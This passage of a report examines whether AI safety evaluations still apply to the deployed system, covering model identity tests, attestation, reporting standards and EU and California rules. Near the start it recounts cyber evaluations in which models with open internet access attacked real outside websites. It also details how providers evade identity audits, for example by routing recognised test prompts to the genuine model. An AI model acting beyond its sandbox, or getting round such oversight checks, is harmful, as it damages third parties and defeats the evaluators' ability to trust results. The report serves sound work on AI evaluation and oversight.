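Irregular's two mistakes, naming a real domain as the target and leaving the internet connection open, were harmful only in combination. The real domain name would have done no harm in a sealed environment, but with the connection open, a model that followed its instructions and attacked the target was attacking somebody's website. The instructions also told the models that they had no internet access, so they had a reason to treat whatever they found, including a real website, as part of the exercise.

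UK AISI, by contrast, had enabled internet access on purpose, so that the models could download tools as a human attacker would. It had also switched off the classifiers that normally block cyber misuse. The instructions named the networks the models were allowed to attack and several systems that were off limits, but didn't mention the rest of the internet. The institute regards this omission as a potential contributing cause, which is suitably cautious, since a model might have ignored a clearer rule. A technical limit, such as allowing access only to approved download sites, would have depended less on the models following instructions.

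The institute identified 19 events. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other 17 involved one or more models from another developer. It noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the evaluation began, and contained the activity within about an hour. On 1 October, UK AISI published an update on the security changes it had made to its evaluations and the work that remained.

Irregular has also reported related incidents with other developers' models in the same test environment. One bad setting affected everything that relied on it, and each developer might have regarded its case as an isolated slip. Testing the connection once from inside the environment would have protected all of them. The test needs repeating whenever someone rebuilds the environment, because a new copy can have a different setting.

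A misconfigured environment also affects the scores, although the attention afterwards was on the outside systems that the models had reached. If an evaluator designs a task to measure what a model can do without internet access, and the model finds the answer online, the score is too high. If the model instead uses up its budget exploring an unrelated website, the score is too low. The evaluator can read the logs to see which runs used the connection and repeat those runs in a sealed environment. Until then, the results apply to a model with internet access, whatever the test plan specified.

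## Testing whether a served model is the one evaluated

An evaluator who tests a hosted AI model knows it only by a name, such as GPT-4o. Users who request the same name weeks or months later may get a different model. In April 2025 an OpenAI update made GPT-4o unusually agreeable, and the company withdrew the update within four days. The name didn't change, so researchers who had tested the model days earlier couldn't know whether their results still applied.

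Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, describe the problem in terms of what a name refers to. A name resolves to a configuration if requests sent to the name reach that configuration. The name is stable over a context, such as a period of time or a group of users, if it resolves to the same configuration throughout. A safety claim is bound if the name it uses is stable over the whole context in which people will rely on the claim, and unbound otherwise. An unbound claim may be true of the system that the evaluator tested, but nobody can recover which system that was.

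The claim "the workshop's hoist is safe" becomes unbound when the owner replaces the hoist but keeps the nameplate. A claim can also be bound for one purpose but not another. For example, if a developer uses different filters in different countries, a finding about the filters may be bound for users in France but not for users elsewhere.

An incorrect claim about a model is hard to correct if it isn't tied to a specific version. Suppose one group reports that a model refuses 95% of dangerous requests, and another group gets 80% a month later. The first group may have made a mistake, the groups may have used different methods, or the developer may have changed the model. If the reports identify the model only by name, readers can't tell which of these happened.

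### OpenAI's fingerprint codes

Developers offer some help in identifying the served model. OpenAI gives some models dated names, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, which are supposed to refer to a fixed version. One of its interfaces also returns a short code called `system_fingerprint` with each answer. According to OpenAI, the code identifies the configuration that produced the answer, and a change in it is a sign that the system has changed.

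Ristea and Mavroudis checked how stable these codes were by collecting 69,600 of them between 11 March and 10 May 2026 from six model names, four of which were dated. They sent requests in batches of 100, always with the same prompt, settings and account, so any variation came from OpenAI's side.

| Model name | Share of the commonest code | Different codes |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 18.8% | 37 |
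| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | 14.8% | 77 |
| gpt-4o | 10.4% | 137 |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 10.2% | 129 |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 8.4% | 163 |
| gpt-4.1 | 7.2% | 223 |

If the most common code appears in 7.2% of the answers, two answers picked at random have the same code at most 7.2% of the time. An evaluator and a later user of gpt-4.1 would therefore nearly always see different codes, even if nothing important had changed, so the codes can't confirm that the user has the system the evaluator tested.

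Most of the 223 codes recorded for one model in two months probably reflect routine differences between servers, since it seems unlikely that OpenAI made that many safety-relevant versions. OpenAI hasn't published exactly what the code covers. The code might change whenever a request goes to a different group of computers, much as rebuilding a program can change its hash. Ristea and Mavroudis didn't compare the answers that came with different codes, so their results don't show that the models' behaviour kept changing.

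The codes do seem to contain some information about the model. The general name gpt-4o shared 121 codes with the August 2024 version, and OpenAI says it was sending gpt-4o requests to that version. The May and November versions shared no codes with any other name. A code previously seen only with a different model would therefore be a reason for concern, but a new code means very little. OpenAI has also marked the field as deprecated and left it out of its newer interface.

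### Comparing two sets of answers

To find out whether behaviour has changed, the evaluator has to compare answers, but requiring them to match word for word would fail honest providers. A language model normally picks each token at random from a weighted list, and small differences in the computer's arithmetic affect the answers even when the randomness is off. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) turned off the randomness and sent 100 questions to several companies that host open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download). They also ran the same models themselves, and the outputs never matched exactly.

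Statistical tests compare the pattern of many answers instead:

1. The evaluator chooses some prompts and fixes the settings.
2. They send the prompts repeatedly to a trusted reference, such as the pre-release model during the evaluation or their own copy of an open-weight model.
3. They send the same prompts to the served model.
4. They calculate a distance between the two sets of answers.
5. They work out how often two sets from the same system would be at least that far apart by chance. This figure is the p-value. If it is below a limit chosen in advance, usually 5%, they conclude that the systems differ.

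Suppose that an evaluator asks each system 100 times to pick red, blue or green. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| Served model | 45 | 35 | 20 |
| Expected from each if they are the same | 52.5 | 32.5 | 15 |

The expected numbers are the averages of the two rows above them. A standard measure of distance, the chi-squared statistic, adds up the squared gaps between observed and expected numbers, each divided by the expected number:

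$$\chi^2 = 2\left(\frac{7.5^2}{52.5} + \frac{2.5^2}{32.5} + \frac{5^2}{15}\right) \approx 5.9$$

The factor of two is there because each gap occurs once for each system. To see whether 5.9 is surprising, the evaluator could write the 200 answers on cards, shuffle them, deal them into two piles of 100 and recalculate the distance. If the evaluator repeated this thousands of times, roughly one shuffle in twenty would give 5.9 or more. With three options, the shortcut $p \approx e^{-\chi^2/2}$ gives about 0.053.

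The p-value is just above the 5% limit, so the evaluator can't conclude that the systems differ, even though the served model picked green twice as often. If the evaluator had asked each system 200 times and got the same proportions, the distance would have doubled to 11.7 and the p-value would have fallen to 0.003. A pass therefore means little unless the evaluator also reports how many answers they collected.

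With the 5% limit, an evaluator who runs this test every day on a model that never changes will get about 18 false alarms a year. Continuous monitoring needs a stricter limit, and the test then needs more answers to detect the same change.

### Model Equality Testing

Counting works for colours, but two long answers are hardly ever identical. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, solved this by measuring how similar each pair of answers is. A function that does this is called a kernel. They tried several, and the most effective was a very simple one that lines up two answers and counts the positions at which both have the same token. For each prompt, the distance is then

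$$D = \bar{k}_{\text{ref}} + \bar{k}_{\text{served}} - 2\,\bar{k}_{\text{between}}$$

where the first two terms are the average similarities of two answers from the reference and of two answers from the served model, and the last is the average similarity of one answer from each. If the systems are the same, all three averages are about equal and $D$ is close to zero. Suppose that two reference answers agree on average at 12 of 50 positions, two served answers agree at 14, and one of each agrees at only 9. Then $D = 12 + 14 - 18 = 8$, and shuffling the answers shows how often chance alone would produce a value that large.

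Gao and colleagues tested this on models they had altered. They used 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a passage from Wikipedia, and collected an average of 10 answers to each. Some models were quantized, meaning their weights were rounded to save memory. Others had a watermark, a slight bias in word choice that lets a company recognise its own text. The test's median power, the share of trials in which it detected the alteration, was 77.4%. It was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit weights from the same weights in 32 bits.

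Replacing one model with another was easier to detect. Among 13 models, the test caught every swap except about a quarter of those between some closely related Llama models. It also often detected a little extra training on computer code, although the prompts had nothing to do with code. An evaluator can therefore sometimes detect a change by asking questions unrelated to the purpose of that change.

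In summer 2024 Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 commercial services, run by nine companies, that offered Meta's Llama models. Meta had published the weights, so they could run their own reference. They allowed for ordinary rounding by failing a service only if it differed from both the 32-bit and the 16-bit version. Eleven services failed. Each audit cost less than a dollar. (Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, one of the nine companies, whose services all passed. The paper discloses this, and states that none of the companies received the results before publication.)

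Failing the test doesn't show what a company did, or that its service was worse. Perplexity's version of one Llama model was about as far from Meta's original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. But its answers seemed less varied than the original's, which a different randomness setting could explain. Among the services tested on programming tasks, the distance between two versions accounted for only about 39% of the variation in how much their scores differed.

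The test has since revealed problems at unofficial resellers of closed models, where customers have little protection. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) describes tests of three such resellers. On mathematics and science questions, the answers from one reseller's "GPT-5" and "GPT-4o-mini" both differed detectably from OpenAI's. According to the same paper, a pass does not prove that a reseller serves the model it advertises, because the test covers only the samples it uses.

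### Cheaper and less conspicuous tests

A provider may notice when someone sends the same prompt repeatedly. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) avoid this by sending the provider 100 ordinary user prompts, once each. They also run each prompt 100 times on their own copy of the model to get reference answers. They then score every answer by how unlikely its words are under that copy and, for each prompt, note where the provider's answer ranks among the 100 reference answers.

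If the models are the same, the provider's answer is equally likely to rank anywhere. About 10 of the 100 answers should be in the most unexpected tenth. If 30 are, the provider is probably running something else. To use the whole spread of ranks, the evaluator converts them to numbers between 0 and 1, sorts them from lowest to highest as $r_1, \dots, r_n$ and calculates

$$W = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(r_i - \frac{i - 0.5}{n}\right)^2 + \frac{1}{12n}$$

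which measures how far the ranks are from being evenly spaced. A value too large to be chance indicates a different system.

Zhu and colleagues measured the average detection rate as the share of answers the provider substituted rose from none to all. The rate was between 86% and 90% for hidden system prompts that told the model to ignore its safety rules, and between 39% and 64% for models with weights rounded to 4 bits. For two of the three models rounded to 8 bits, it was about 5%, no better than the false alarm rate. A safety evaluator can probably accept this pattern, since a hidden instruction to misbehave matters more than most rounding.

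The rank test is also less sensitive to trivial differences in format. Hugging Face's service left out the space at the beginning of each answer from a Mistral model. This moved every character by one position, so the test that compares positions reported a difference in every trial. After the researchers restored the space, it reported a difference in only 21% of trials. The rank test reported a difference in 19% of trials even without the correction.

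The main drawback is that the evaluator needs a copy of the weights. That excludes most commercial models unless the developer helps.

Some services return the probabilities of the most likely next tokens along with the answer. These contain much more information than the chosen token alone. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that sends the prompt "x", requests a single token and records the probabilities of that token and the alternatives. The probabilities vary slightly between requests, so the test compares averages. In experiments on small open-weight models, it detected a single step of extra training. Checking a service every hour for a year would cost about $0.14, compared with $146 for Model Equality Testing.

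At that price the researchers could monitor 189 services every hour for more than four months. They found likely changes at rates ranging from 0.8 a year per service at the provider Chutes to 2.2 at Fireworks. They can tell when a service changed, but not whether the company changed the weights, the software or the hardware. An evaluator can use the date to decide when to repeat a safety test. The method is limited mainly by access, because only 23% of the services they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to hundreds of models, returned the probabilities.

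For the remaining services, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) proposes looking for prompts where the model assigns nearly equal probability to two tokens. Even a small change to the model can then alter which one it picks. This method reportedly costs a thirtieth as much as the next cheapest one that uses only the model's answers.

The cheapest way to check a current commercial model's identity resembles the colour example. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, ask five simple multiple-choice questions 50 times each and compare the answers with 1,000 stored reference answers to each question. They combine the five results into a single p-value. For the four models whose audit costs they calculated, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, an audit cost 0.3 to 4.8 cents and was correct more than 99.5% of the time.

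They then kept the model the same and changed its system prompt or settings. GPT-6 Sol failed every audit after the larger changes, such as giving the model a persona or a long introductory text, and often failed after some minor ones. But Claude Sonnet 5.5 and DeepSeek Flash passed every audit after certain large changes. An audit can therefore fail because the developer rewrote a system prompt, or pass despite a substantial change to one.

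### Substitutions that escape detection

Cai and colleagues looked for ways a provider could cheat. One was rounding the weights to 8 bits, which was hard to detect. They trained text classifiers to tell a rounded model's answers from the original's, and the classifiers were right about half the time, about the same as guessing. The same kind of classifier can distinguish unrelated models with about 98% accuracy.

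Mixing the answers from two models also evaded detection. When a fifth of the answers came from the substitute, Model Equality Testing detected the mixing only about as often as it raises false alarms. With smaller models, the test's power stayed below 20% even when every answer came from the substitute. Gao and colleagues reported 77.4%, so an evaluator shouldn't assume that a published power figure holds for another model or another kind of change.

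A provider can also recognise the test by comparing incoming prompts with well-known benchmarks. It can then send any matches to the genuine model and serve ordinary customers the cheaper one. The simplest test is to ask the model what it is, but this is even easier to defeat. Cai and colleagues used a system prompt to tell three other models that they were Llama, which made the models' answers about their own identity much less reliable.

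A provider can also mislead an evaluator unintentionally. The safeguards on GPT-5.5 depend on who is asking, so an evaluator with a vetted account could get the same answers month after month while the public's filters change. Ristea and Mavroudis advise using several accounts, locations and patterns of use. They also suggest using a public set of prompts, so that anyone can repeat the test, and a private set that changes over time. The private prompts may reveal a difference even if the provider has tuned its service to pass the public test, but outsiders can't check the private results.

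The choice of prompts matters just as much when nobody is cheating. If a developer relaxes only the filter for dangerous biology, the service will still respond as before when asked to pick a colour, so a test that uses only such prompts will miss the change. A test used to support a finding about safeguards therefore has to include some requests that those safeguards should block and some harmless ones that they should allow.

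An alarm can be correct without revealing which part of the system changed. If the served model picks red 45% of the time, its weights may produce that rate directly, or they may produce 60%, which other software lowers to 45%. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (Camargo, 2026) proves the general case. If a model gives a token the probability $P$ and somebody wants it to be $Q$, software between the model and the user can multiply $P$ by $Q/P$. As long as $P$ isn't zero, the result is exactly the same as from a model that produces $Q$ by itself. This ambiguity doesn't affect the decision to repeat a safety test, but it makes it harder to decide which tests to repeat.

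### Attestation

Attestation provides evidence about the computer that produces the answers. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a processor whose contents the computer's owner can't read or alter. Intel and AMD build this into some ordinary processors, and Nvidia builds it into recent AI chips. A model service needs it in both kinds of chip, because the ordinary processor controls the AI chip.

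Cai and colleagues built a small service of this kind. Several checks take place before it answers anything:

1. As the sealed system starts, the processor computes a hash of the core of the operating system and its start-up files. This hash is called the measurement.
2. A program among those start-up files checks the disk, which holds the rest of the operating system and the program that runs the model.
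3. That program checks the hash of the model's weights.
4. It also creates a pair of cryptographic keys and keeps the private one inside the sealed area.
5. The processor signs a report that contains the measurement and ties it to the public key.

Each item in this chain checks the next one. If someone alters the program that checks the weights, the disk check fails, and if they alter the disk check, the measurement changes.

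The evaluator first verifies that the signature comes from a genuine chip. Then they compare the measurement with the one they expect, which they can calculate themselves if the software is public and its build is reproducible. They also confirm that their encrypted connection uses the key from the report, because otherwise the provider could show them the report from one computer and answer from another. Finally, they compare the hash of the weights with the one recorded during the evaluation. The developer can keep the weights secret, since the evaluator needs only the hash. The software that runs the model must be open to inspection, though. Otherwise, the evaluator learns only that the same unknown program is still running.

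The protection appears to slow the model modestly. Cai and colleagues ran a small Llama model on one Nvidia chip with and without it. With one request at a time, the protected version took 9% longer to begin its answer and produced 15% fewer tokens per second. With 64 requests at once, it took 16% longer to begin but produced 3% fewer tokens per second. The largest models run on many chips, so their slowdown could be quite different.

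Attestation reduces the number of people an evaluator has to trust, but the evaluator must still trust that the chip's manufacturer designed the protection properly and kept its signing keys safe. Someone must also have read the software and confirmed that it checks the weights. Ristea and Mavroudis add that the provider must have set the system up correctly, and that attestation doesn't help against a provider who controls the entire process of issuing the reports.

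The report also covers only what is inside the sealed area:

| Part of the configuration | Does the report cover it? |
|---|---|
| Weights | Yes, if the attested program checks their hash |
| Software that runs the model, and its built-in settings | Yes |
| System prompt | Only if it is stored inside the sealed area and checked there |
| Classifiers and monitors | Only if they run in a sealed area with a report of their own, or in the same one |
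| Account controls, and the software that decides which version each user gets | Usually not |
| Websites and other tools that the model uses | No |

These gaps matter more for findings about safeguards than for findings about what the model can do. Chauvin and colleagues mention three occasions in 2025 when an altered system prompt reached people using Grok, xAI's model, on the social network X. Attesting only the weights would not have detected these changes.

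Every software patch produces a new measurement, and the evaluator then has to decide whether the old finding still applies to the new version. Judging by OpenAI's fingerprint codes, a large service may run many slightly different versions at once. The evaluator would need a list of acceptable measurements and a reason for accepting each.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A provider can also prove mathematically which model produced an answer. It first publishes a commitment, a number similar to a hash, which ties it to one set of weights without revealing them. With each answer it sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that those weights produced the answer and reveals nothing else about them. A provider that used different weights couldn't produce a valid proof. The evaluator has to trust the mathematics and the software that implements it, but not a chip manufacturer.

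The obstacle to such proofs is the amount of computation they require. Gao and colleagues cite a system from 2022 that took 41 minutes to prove one prediction by MobileNet, a small image-recognition network. A language model makes one prediction for every token, so at that speed proving a 500-token answer would take about two weeks, and a large language model is far bigger than MobileNet. Researchers have since developed proof systems specifically for language models, so the 2022 figure is a poor guide to how long proofs take today. But Cai and colleagues still described the overhead for large models as substantial in 2025, and Ristea and Mavroudis described the whole approach as a subject of active research in 2026. Attestation, which added between 3% and 16% overhead in the one small test, is much closer to being usable.

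A proof about the weights has the same gaps as an attestation of the weights. It cannot show whether the provider has switched off a classifier, or whether some users' requests go to a different model and are answered without any proof.

### Choosing a test for each kind of provider

Attestation is the strongest option when the developer cooperates, and Ristea and Mavroudis recommend it where regulators will rely on the result. Most of the effort goes into building the system, so an evaluator may have to manage without it for now. They can still record reference answers during the evaluation and compare them with the released model's, which takes very little effort. This requires access to the launch candidate with all its safeguards on. If they have only a version with reduced refusals, it will differ from the released model by design, and the comparison will fail even if the developer has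 done everything it promised. If the developer let the evaluator run the weights on its own premises, the rank test would also be possible.

When another company hosts an open-weight model, the evaluator doesn't need anyone's permission to download the weights, run the reference and use either Model Equality Testing or the rank test. It makes sense to include a reference at each common level of rounding, so that an ordinary 16-bit service doesn't fail. Closed models on another company's servers, such as OpenAI's models on Microsoft's Azure, are harder to check because the developer's own service has to act as the reference, and it may have different filters or may have changed since the evaluation. If the two services differ, the evaluator still has to find out which of them, if either, matches the system they tested.

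If a provider won't cooperate, the evaluator can examine only the service's answers. They can send ordinary-looking prompts from several accounts and record the answers from the first day, so that later changes show up. But without a trusted reference, they can't establish that the service initially matched the evaluated model, and a provider that recognises the prompts can pass indefinitely. If the service fails and the evaluator has ruled out chance and formatting, they have a specific date and specific answers to ask the provider about. If it passes, the evaluator should publish the test dates, the number of answers and the smallest change the test could reliably have detected.

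## Keeping an AI evaluation tied to the system in use

Comparing answers can reveal that a service has changed since a certain date, but this helps readers of an evaluation only if it records which system it covered. Developers usually publish their safety results in model reports, also called system cards, which often leave out basic details of method. After consulting 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological abilities in *STREAM (ChemBio)*.

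### What a report has to record

STREAM sets two levels for most items, a minimum and full credit. Three of its items connect the test to the release:

- The report must state which versions the evaluators tested, whether any of them was identical to the released one, and whether each had the full set of safeguards or a reduced set. If the evaluators tested only earlier or alternative versions, full credit requires an estimate of how their capability differs from that of the release.
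- For each test, the report must list the active safeguards and state whether the testers tried to get past them. Full credit requires some measure of how hard they tried, such as the hours they spent.
- The report must describe the prompts, tools and harness. Full credit requires the limits on time or tokens as well, and the settings that control randomness.

The capability estimate is the hardest of these to supply, because nobody has an established method for it. McCaslin and colleagues suggest running both versions on a test where neither scores close to the maximum, or describing how their training differed. They also accept a brief description in words. OpenAI's remark that SecureBio's checkpoints of GPT-5.5 "differed slightly" from the release may barely qualify, although it leaves out the direction of the difference. Readers can't safely guess the direction either. In two chemical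 and biological tests of an OpenAI model, the version with safeguards scored higher, even though one would expect safeguards to lower a model's score on dangerous questions.

Even the standard's own sample text identifies a model version ambiguously. It describes two versions of a fictional model, Apex 2.7, and gives each a timestamp precise to the second. One version's date, 15/12/2024, puts the day first, but the release date, 1/20/2025, puts the month first, so the other version's date, 1/11/2024, could mean 1 November or 11 January. A hash of the weights would avoid this ambiguity.

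STREAM covers the quality of the reporting, not of the tests, so a developer could test an unsuitable version and still get full credit for saying so clearly.

### An invented report with one item missing

Suppose that an evaluator publishes this about a fictional model:

> Larch 3 correctly answered 60 of 200 questions about handling dangerous viruses (30%). Specialists averaged 55%. We tested the 2 May checkpoint, but the company released the 20 May checkpoint. The content filter was off, but the model's trained refusals were on, and it refused 10 questions. On 500 ordinary biology questions, the 2 May checkpoint scored 61% and the 20 May checkpoint scored 64%. We conclude that the released model knows less about this subject than specialists do.

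A reader can check the conclusion with a rough bound. Counting all ten refused questions as correct would raise the model's score to 35%. The released checkpoint did three points better on ordinary biology, and adding those gives 38%, still 17 points below the specialists. The evaluator needs some of that margin because a score on 200 questions is imprecise and the extra training could have helped more with viruses than with biology in general.

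Now remove one item at a time.

| Missing item | What still holds | What no longer holds |
|---|---|---|
| Which checkpoint was tested and which was released | Some version of Larch 3 scored 30% | Any conclusion about the released model |
| Which safeguards were on, and the number of refusals | The 2 May checkpoint gave 60 correct answers in an unknown set-up | That the model lacked the knowledge, since a filter could have blocked the other 140 answers |
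| The comparison on ordinary biology | The 2 May checkpoint knew less than specialists, even allowing for refusals | That the released model does, unless 18 days of further training added less than 20 points |

In the last case, the report would still meet STREAM's minimum requirement on versions. A reader who thinks a 20-point gain in 18 days is implausible may reasonably accept the conclusion anyway, but would be relying on their own evidence rather than the report's. No version of this report would have supported a claim that the content filter works, because the filter was off.

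Even the complete report describes the model only as it was on 20 May. The law and the company's promises determine whether anyone has to update the report after the company retrains the model in June.

### What the rules require when a model changes

In the European Union, companies can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. According to the European Commission, the code's *Safety & Security Chapter* matters only to the few providers of the most advanced models. The experts who led the drafting assumed there would be 5 to 15 such providers. The Future of Life Institute reproduces the chapter.

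Before releasing a model, a company that has signed the code must prepare a report for the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for these models. The report includes the system prompt and describes the versions on the market and how their risks and safeguards differ. The company must also justify its view that the risks are acceptable and list the foreseeable conditions under which this justification would no longer hold.

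The company must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" the justification. The code's examples include a material change in the model's capabilities through further training, additional tools or more computing power for each answer. If the company makes such a change on purpose, it must finish a new risk assessment and the updated report before users get the changed model. It can reuse parts of the old assessment that are still appropriate. For its most capable models, the company must also send an update at least every six months, with exceptions such as a model that hasn't changed.

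How the code applies depends on the meaning of "materially", which its glossary doesn't define. The glossary does define "model", broadly enough to include versions that differ only in their tools or safeguards, so a company can't argue that a weaker filter is irrelevant because the weights are the same. But the company is the first to judge whether the weaker filter is a material change.

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm ZwillGen. National Law Review says it applies to developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. These developers must publish a transparency report when they deploy a new model or a "substantially modified version of an existing frontier model", a phrase that appears in both the California Legislature's analysis of the bill and the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus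 on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

The law doesn't define "substantially modified". It lets developers with annual revenue above $500 million decide what counts, but they must explain how they decide in a published safety framework. Outsiders can then compare a developer's decision with its stated policy, although two developers could adopt very different policies and both comply.

If a developer made its biology filter half as sensitive without changing the model's weights, an earlier evaluation of the safeguards would be out of date. But the developer could argue that it had modified the service and not the model, because the law defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it.

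The two sets of rules also differ on outside evaluation. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the EU code requires independent external evaluations unless the model is similarly safe to one that already complies or the company can't find a qualified evaluator. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to cover its use of third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them. A developer can describe its outside testing accurately even if nobody outside the company has checked the final version.

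### Medical devices and changes approved in advance

The U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a partial answer to the question of how to define a significant change. A manufacturer normally needs a new authorisation for a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. This is awkward for AI software, which manufacturers may want to retrain regularly. Since 2022, U.S. law has allowed the FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without applying again.

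The FDA's guidance for AI devices divides the plan into three parts. The manufacturer first describes the specific modifications it intends to make. It then sets out a protocol for each, covering the data, the retraining, the tests, the pass criteria and how the update will reach users. Finally, it assesses the benefits and risks of the modifications, including their combined effect.

In this invented example, software looks for wrist fractures in X-rays of adults. Its plan allows the manufacturer to retrain it on images from new brands of scanner and release the new version to hospitals if that version finds at least 92% of fractures and correctly clears at least 88% of healthy wrists in images it has never seen. A version that scores 93% and 85% can't go to hospitals, even though it finds more fractures than the plan requires. A version for children's wrists is outside the plan whatever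 it scores, because the FDA authorised the device only for adults.

The plan works because the device has one narrow job and an accepted measure of success. Developers of general-purpose models could copy it for similar changes, such as a stricter filter or a correction to the system prompt. A new checkpoint is much harder to cover, because nobody can list in advance what the extra training will change. The FDA also judges the plan before the manufacturer makes the change, and the manufacturer then runs the tests itself. The outside reviewer therefore sees the intended change and not the changed device, as in the Czech procedure for modifying nuclear plants.

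### Outside access after release

An evaluator whose access ends on release day can't tell whether a later update matters. Under the EU code, companies must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards. They must also provide the models' written reasoning if it exists. Companies can't normally delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days, and they can't train on the test questions without permission. The duty doesn't apply if the model counts as similarly safe to an accepted reference model.

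Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose going further, with auditors who examine the whole company and have access to confidential information. They match the frequency of checks to the speed of change:

| What the auditors check | How often |
|---|---|
| Management, safety culture, security | Once or twice a year |
| Training runs, releases, further training, incidents | Each time one occurs |
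| The behaviour and settings of the live service | Continuously, by automated monitoring |

Each certificate would state what counts as a material change and which conditions the certificate depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how users reach the model. After a material change, the certificate would be flagged or downgraded until the auditors had reviewed it. Brundage and colleagues point to aviation, where an organisation must have its approval amended if it changes so much that it no longer meets the requirements. They admit that AI has no agreed threshold for a material change, whereas financial auditors have long worked with one.

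The paper also grades audits into four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which it considers the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but the top two levels aren't yet feasible. An auditor who now confirms that the tested and served versions match is therefore probably trusting the company for part of the evidence. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, which could gain from a demand for audits. This is a reason to examine the proposed costs and benefits carefully, but it doesn't weaken the case for dated and conditional certificates.

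In September 2026 Anthropic promised to accept embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company, and OpenAI said it would match the promise. Whether this helps identify versions depends on what the evaluators can see. Access to the model alone would add little to what a pre-release tester already gets. An embedded evaluator with the record of changes to the live service could compare the hash of the weights in use with the hash from the evaluation, and see which filters apply to which accounts. Long contact also carries the risk that evaluators will accept too much, as the Nimrod's independent adviser did with its safety case despite having years to question it.

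People outside the company can examine only the system's answers. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) argues that no single group sees enough. Internal teams have the deepest technical access, while researchers and users often notice behaviour that controlled tests don't produce.

### Deciding how much to repeat

Nobody can re-test every update. In two months, gpt-4.1 returned 223 fingerprint codes. If each had needed two weeks of testing, one team would have taken more than eight years to test them all, and most of that work would probably have been wasted.

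A developer might offer monitoring of the live service as a cheaper substitute for testing, but Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, warn against treating monitoring data as test results. In their example, companies testing self-driving cars in California had to report how often the automated system disengaged. The companies drove on different roads in different conditions, so the figures can't show whose cars are safer. Crash counts are also hard to compare without the distance driven. One study of Waymo's cars recorded both over 7.14 million miles, but its results apply only to comparable roads and conditions.

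If a chat service's filter blocks 400 conversations in May and 200 in June, after an update, fewer people may have asked for dangerous help, or the filter may be missing half of the dangerous requests. The developer can find out with a short test that sends the filter requests it should block.

A practical scheme therefore matches the response to the change.

| What happens | Response |
|---|---|
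| No announced change, or a routine change to the servers | Confirm identity, by attestation or by comparing answers |
| The identity check fails without explanation | Ask the developer what changed, and run a short test set |
| A new system prompt, filter or tool | Run a short test set that concentrates on the changed part |
| A new checkpoint under the same name | Run a short test set on every main finding, and re-evaluate fully any finding that had little margin |
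| A new model, a new group of users, much more computing power, or a serious successful attack | Re-evaluate fully every finding that it could affect |

The EU code is compatible with such a scheme, since companies are expected to run "lighter-touch" evaluations at trigger points that they choose and justify, and to do a full assessment if the results show that one is needed.

The short test set has to be long enough to notice a change that matters. Suppose that the original evaluation found that 5% of dangerous requests got past the safeguards. After each update, the evaluator sends 100 such requests and orders a full evaluation if more than 10 get through. If the true share is now $q$, the chance of an alarm is

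$$1 - \sum_{k=0}^{10} \binom{100}{k} q^k (1-q)^{100-k}$$

| True share that gets through | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|
| 5% (no change) | 1% |
| 10% | 42% |
| 15% | 90% |

The test rarely raises a false alarm and usually catches a tripling of the failure rate, but it misses a doubling more than half the time. If a doubling would overturn the original finding, the evaluator needs more requests. The calculation also assumes the requests are a fair sample of what attackers would try, which is another reason to replace some of them each time.

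Each result also needs to be compared with the original evaluation, not just with the previous update. If 5% of requests get through at first and each monthly update lets through one more in every hundred, no update looks noticeably worse than the last, but after ten months the share is 15%. Plant engineers guard against the same problem by adding up small changes to a pipe's calculated stress.

Someone still has to place each update in the right row. The developer knows what it changed but has a reason to call the change routine, like a reactor owner whose own staff decide whether a modification needs the regulator's approval. The evaluator can reduce this problem by agreeing on the triggers with the developer before release and by running the identity check without waiting for an announcement. If the check fails when the developer has reported no change, the evaluator has grounds to ask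 how the developer classified its other updates.

Urgent repairs need an exception, because delaying the fix for a serious jailbreak by a week of tests would leave users exposed to a known weakness. It makes more sense to release the fix at once, mark the old safeguard findings as unconfirmed for the new version, and run the short test set within a few days.
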